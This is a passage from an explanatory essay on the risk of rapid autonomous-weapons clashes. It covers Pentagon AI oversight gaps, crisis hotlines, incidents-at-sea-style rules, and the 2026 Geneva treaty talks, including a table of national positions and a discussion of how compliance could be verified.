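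Domestic auditors can see more. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 US Government Accountability Office report on a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered ten projects out of more than 300, some at an early stage, and asked about general AI guidelines, not Directive 3000.09. Still, not knowing whether anyone will monitor a system is a serious gap when its software and its enemy will both keep changing.

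### Communication between rivals

Leaders cannot talk quickly enough to stop an exchange of fire that lasts seconds, but they may be able to prevent the next one. If a machine sinks a patrol boat by mistake, a call within the hour could persuade the other government to wait before sending bombers.

A communication channel between rivals has to exist before a crisis, and both sides have to use it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. After a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

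Agreements on behaviour rely more on rules set in advance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which told their ships and aircraft how to behave near each other and barred simulated attacks on the other side's ships. *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Such an agreement could, for example, require an uncrewed vessel to keep a minimum distance from foreign warships and show a signal when operating autonomously.

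Such rules give away some information. A force that announces where its drones patrol makes them easier to avoid or ambush, and one that marks its autonomous boats may invite the enemy to test their reactions. A government can also lie about an accident, so its explanation is more convincing if it also takes a visible step, such as pulling its remaining boats back 50 km. That step would be believable because the navy would lose its position for a few hours.

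### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, but governments disagree about whether to add specific rules and whether those rules should be legally binding.

In November 2023, member states asked a group of government experts to agree on the elements of a possible instrument (United Nations, *Final report*, 2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states willing to start negotiations on the basis of the group's text. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 and left the instrument's legal status open, according to a United Nations transcript.

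The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Its members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

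About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the convention requires consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* describe the main opponents and supporters. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports Ukraine's position, and a second United Nations transcript gives Turkey's view of the experts' report.

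| State or group | Position in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Israel | Opposed a commitment to binding rules | The News International |
| Russia | Opposed binding rules and raised procedural objections that led to cancelled meetings | The News International |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument | Khaama Press |
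| Ukraine | Supported a new protocol or was open to one | LB.ua |
| Turkey | Ready to accept the experts' report, subject to its own stated understanding of the elements | United Nations |

In a 2022 paper for the expert group, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them narrowly. To meet the definition, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once it has started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would not affect most systems now under development.

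A treaty would have to regulate how weapons are designed and used, because diplomats cannot intervene in a ten-second fight. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict others. Stop Killer Robots has a similar position and also wants a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

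These proposals would do more to protect civilians than to prevent a flash war. The fastest exchanges may involve machines attacking missiles, drones and ships, and a ban on targeting people would not cover those attacks. A ban on unpredictable weapons could help, but two systems that are each predictable in tests may still behave unpredictably when they meet. To reduce that risk, a treaty would also need rules on distance, time limits and the right to stop a fight.

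The military objection is that a country obeying the treaty could lose to one that cheated, since inspectors would struggle to check software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, suggest that armed forces keep tamper-proof records of each attack and the human decision behind it. Inspectors could later ask for the records of a disputed strike. The records might expose a false account after a battle, but they would not stop a government from switching to autonomous control during it.

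A treaty can still be useful without inspections. The convention's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system, yet no army is known to have adopted such lasers as standard weapons. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban, and they value autonomous defences far more.

Countries that want binding rules could also negotiate outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines took this route in 1997. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared having to fight Russia without mines.
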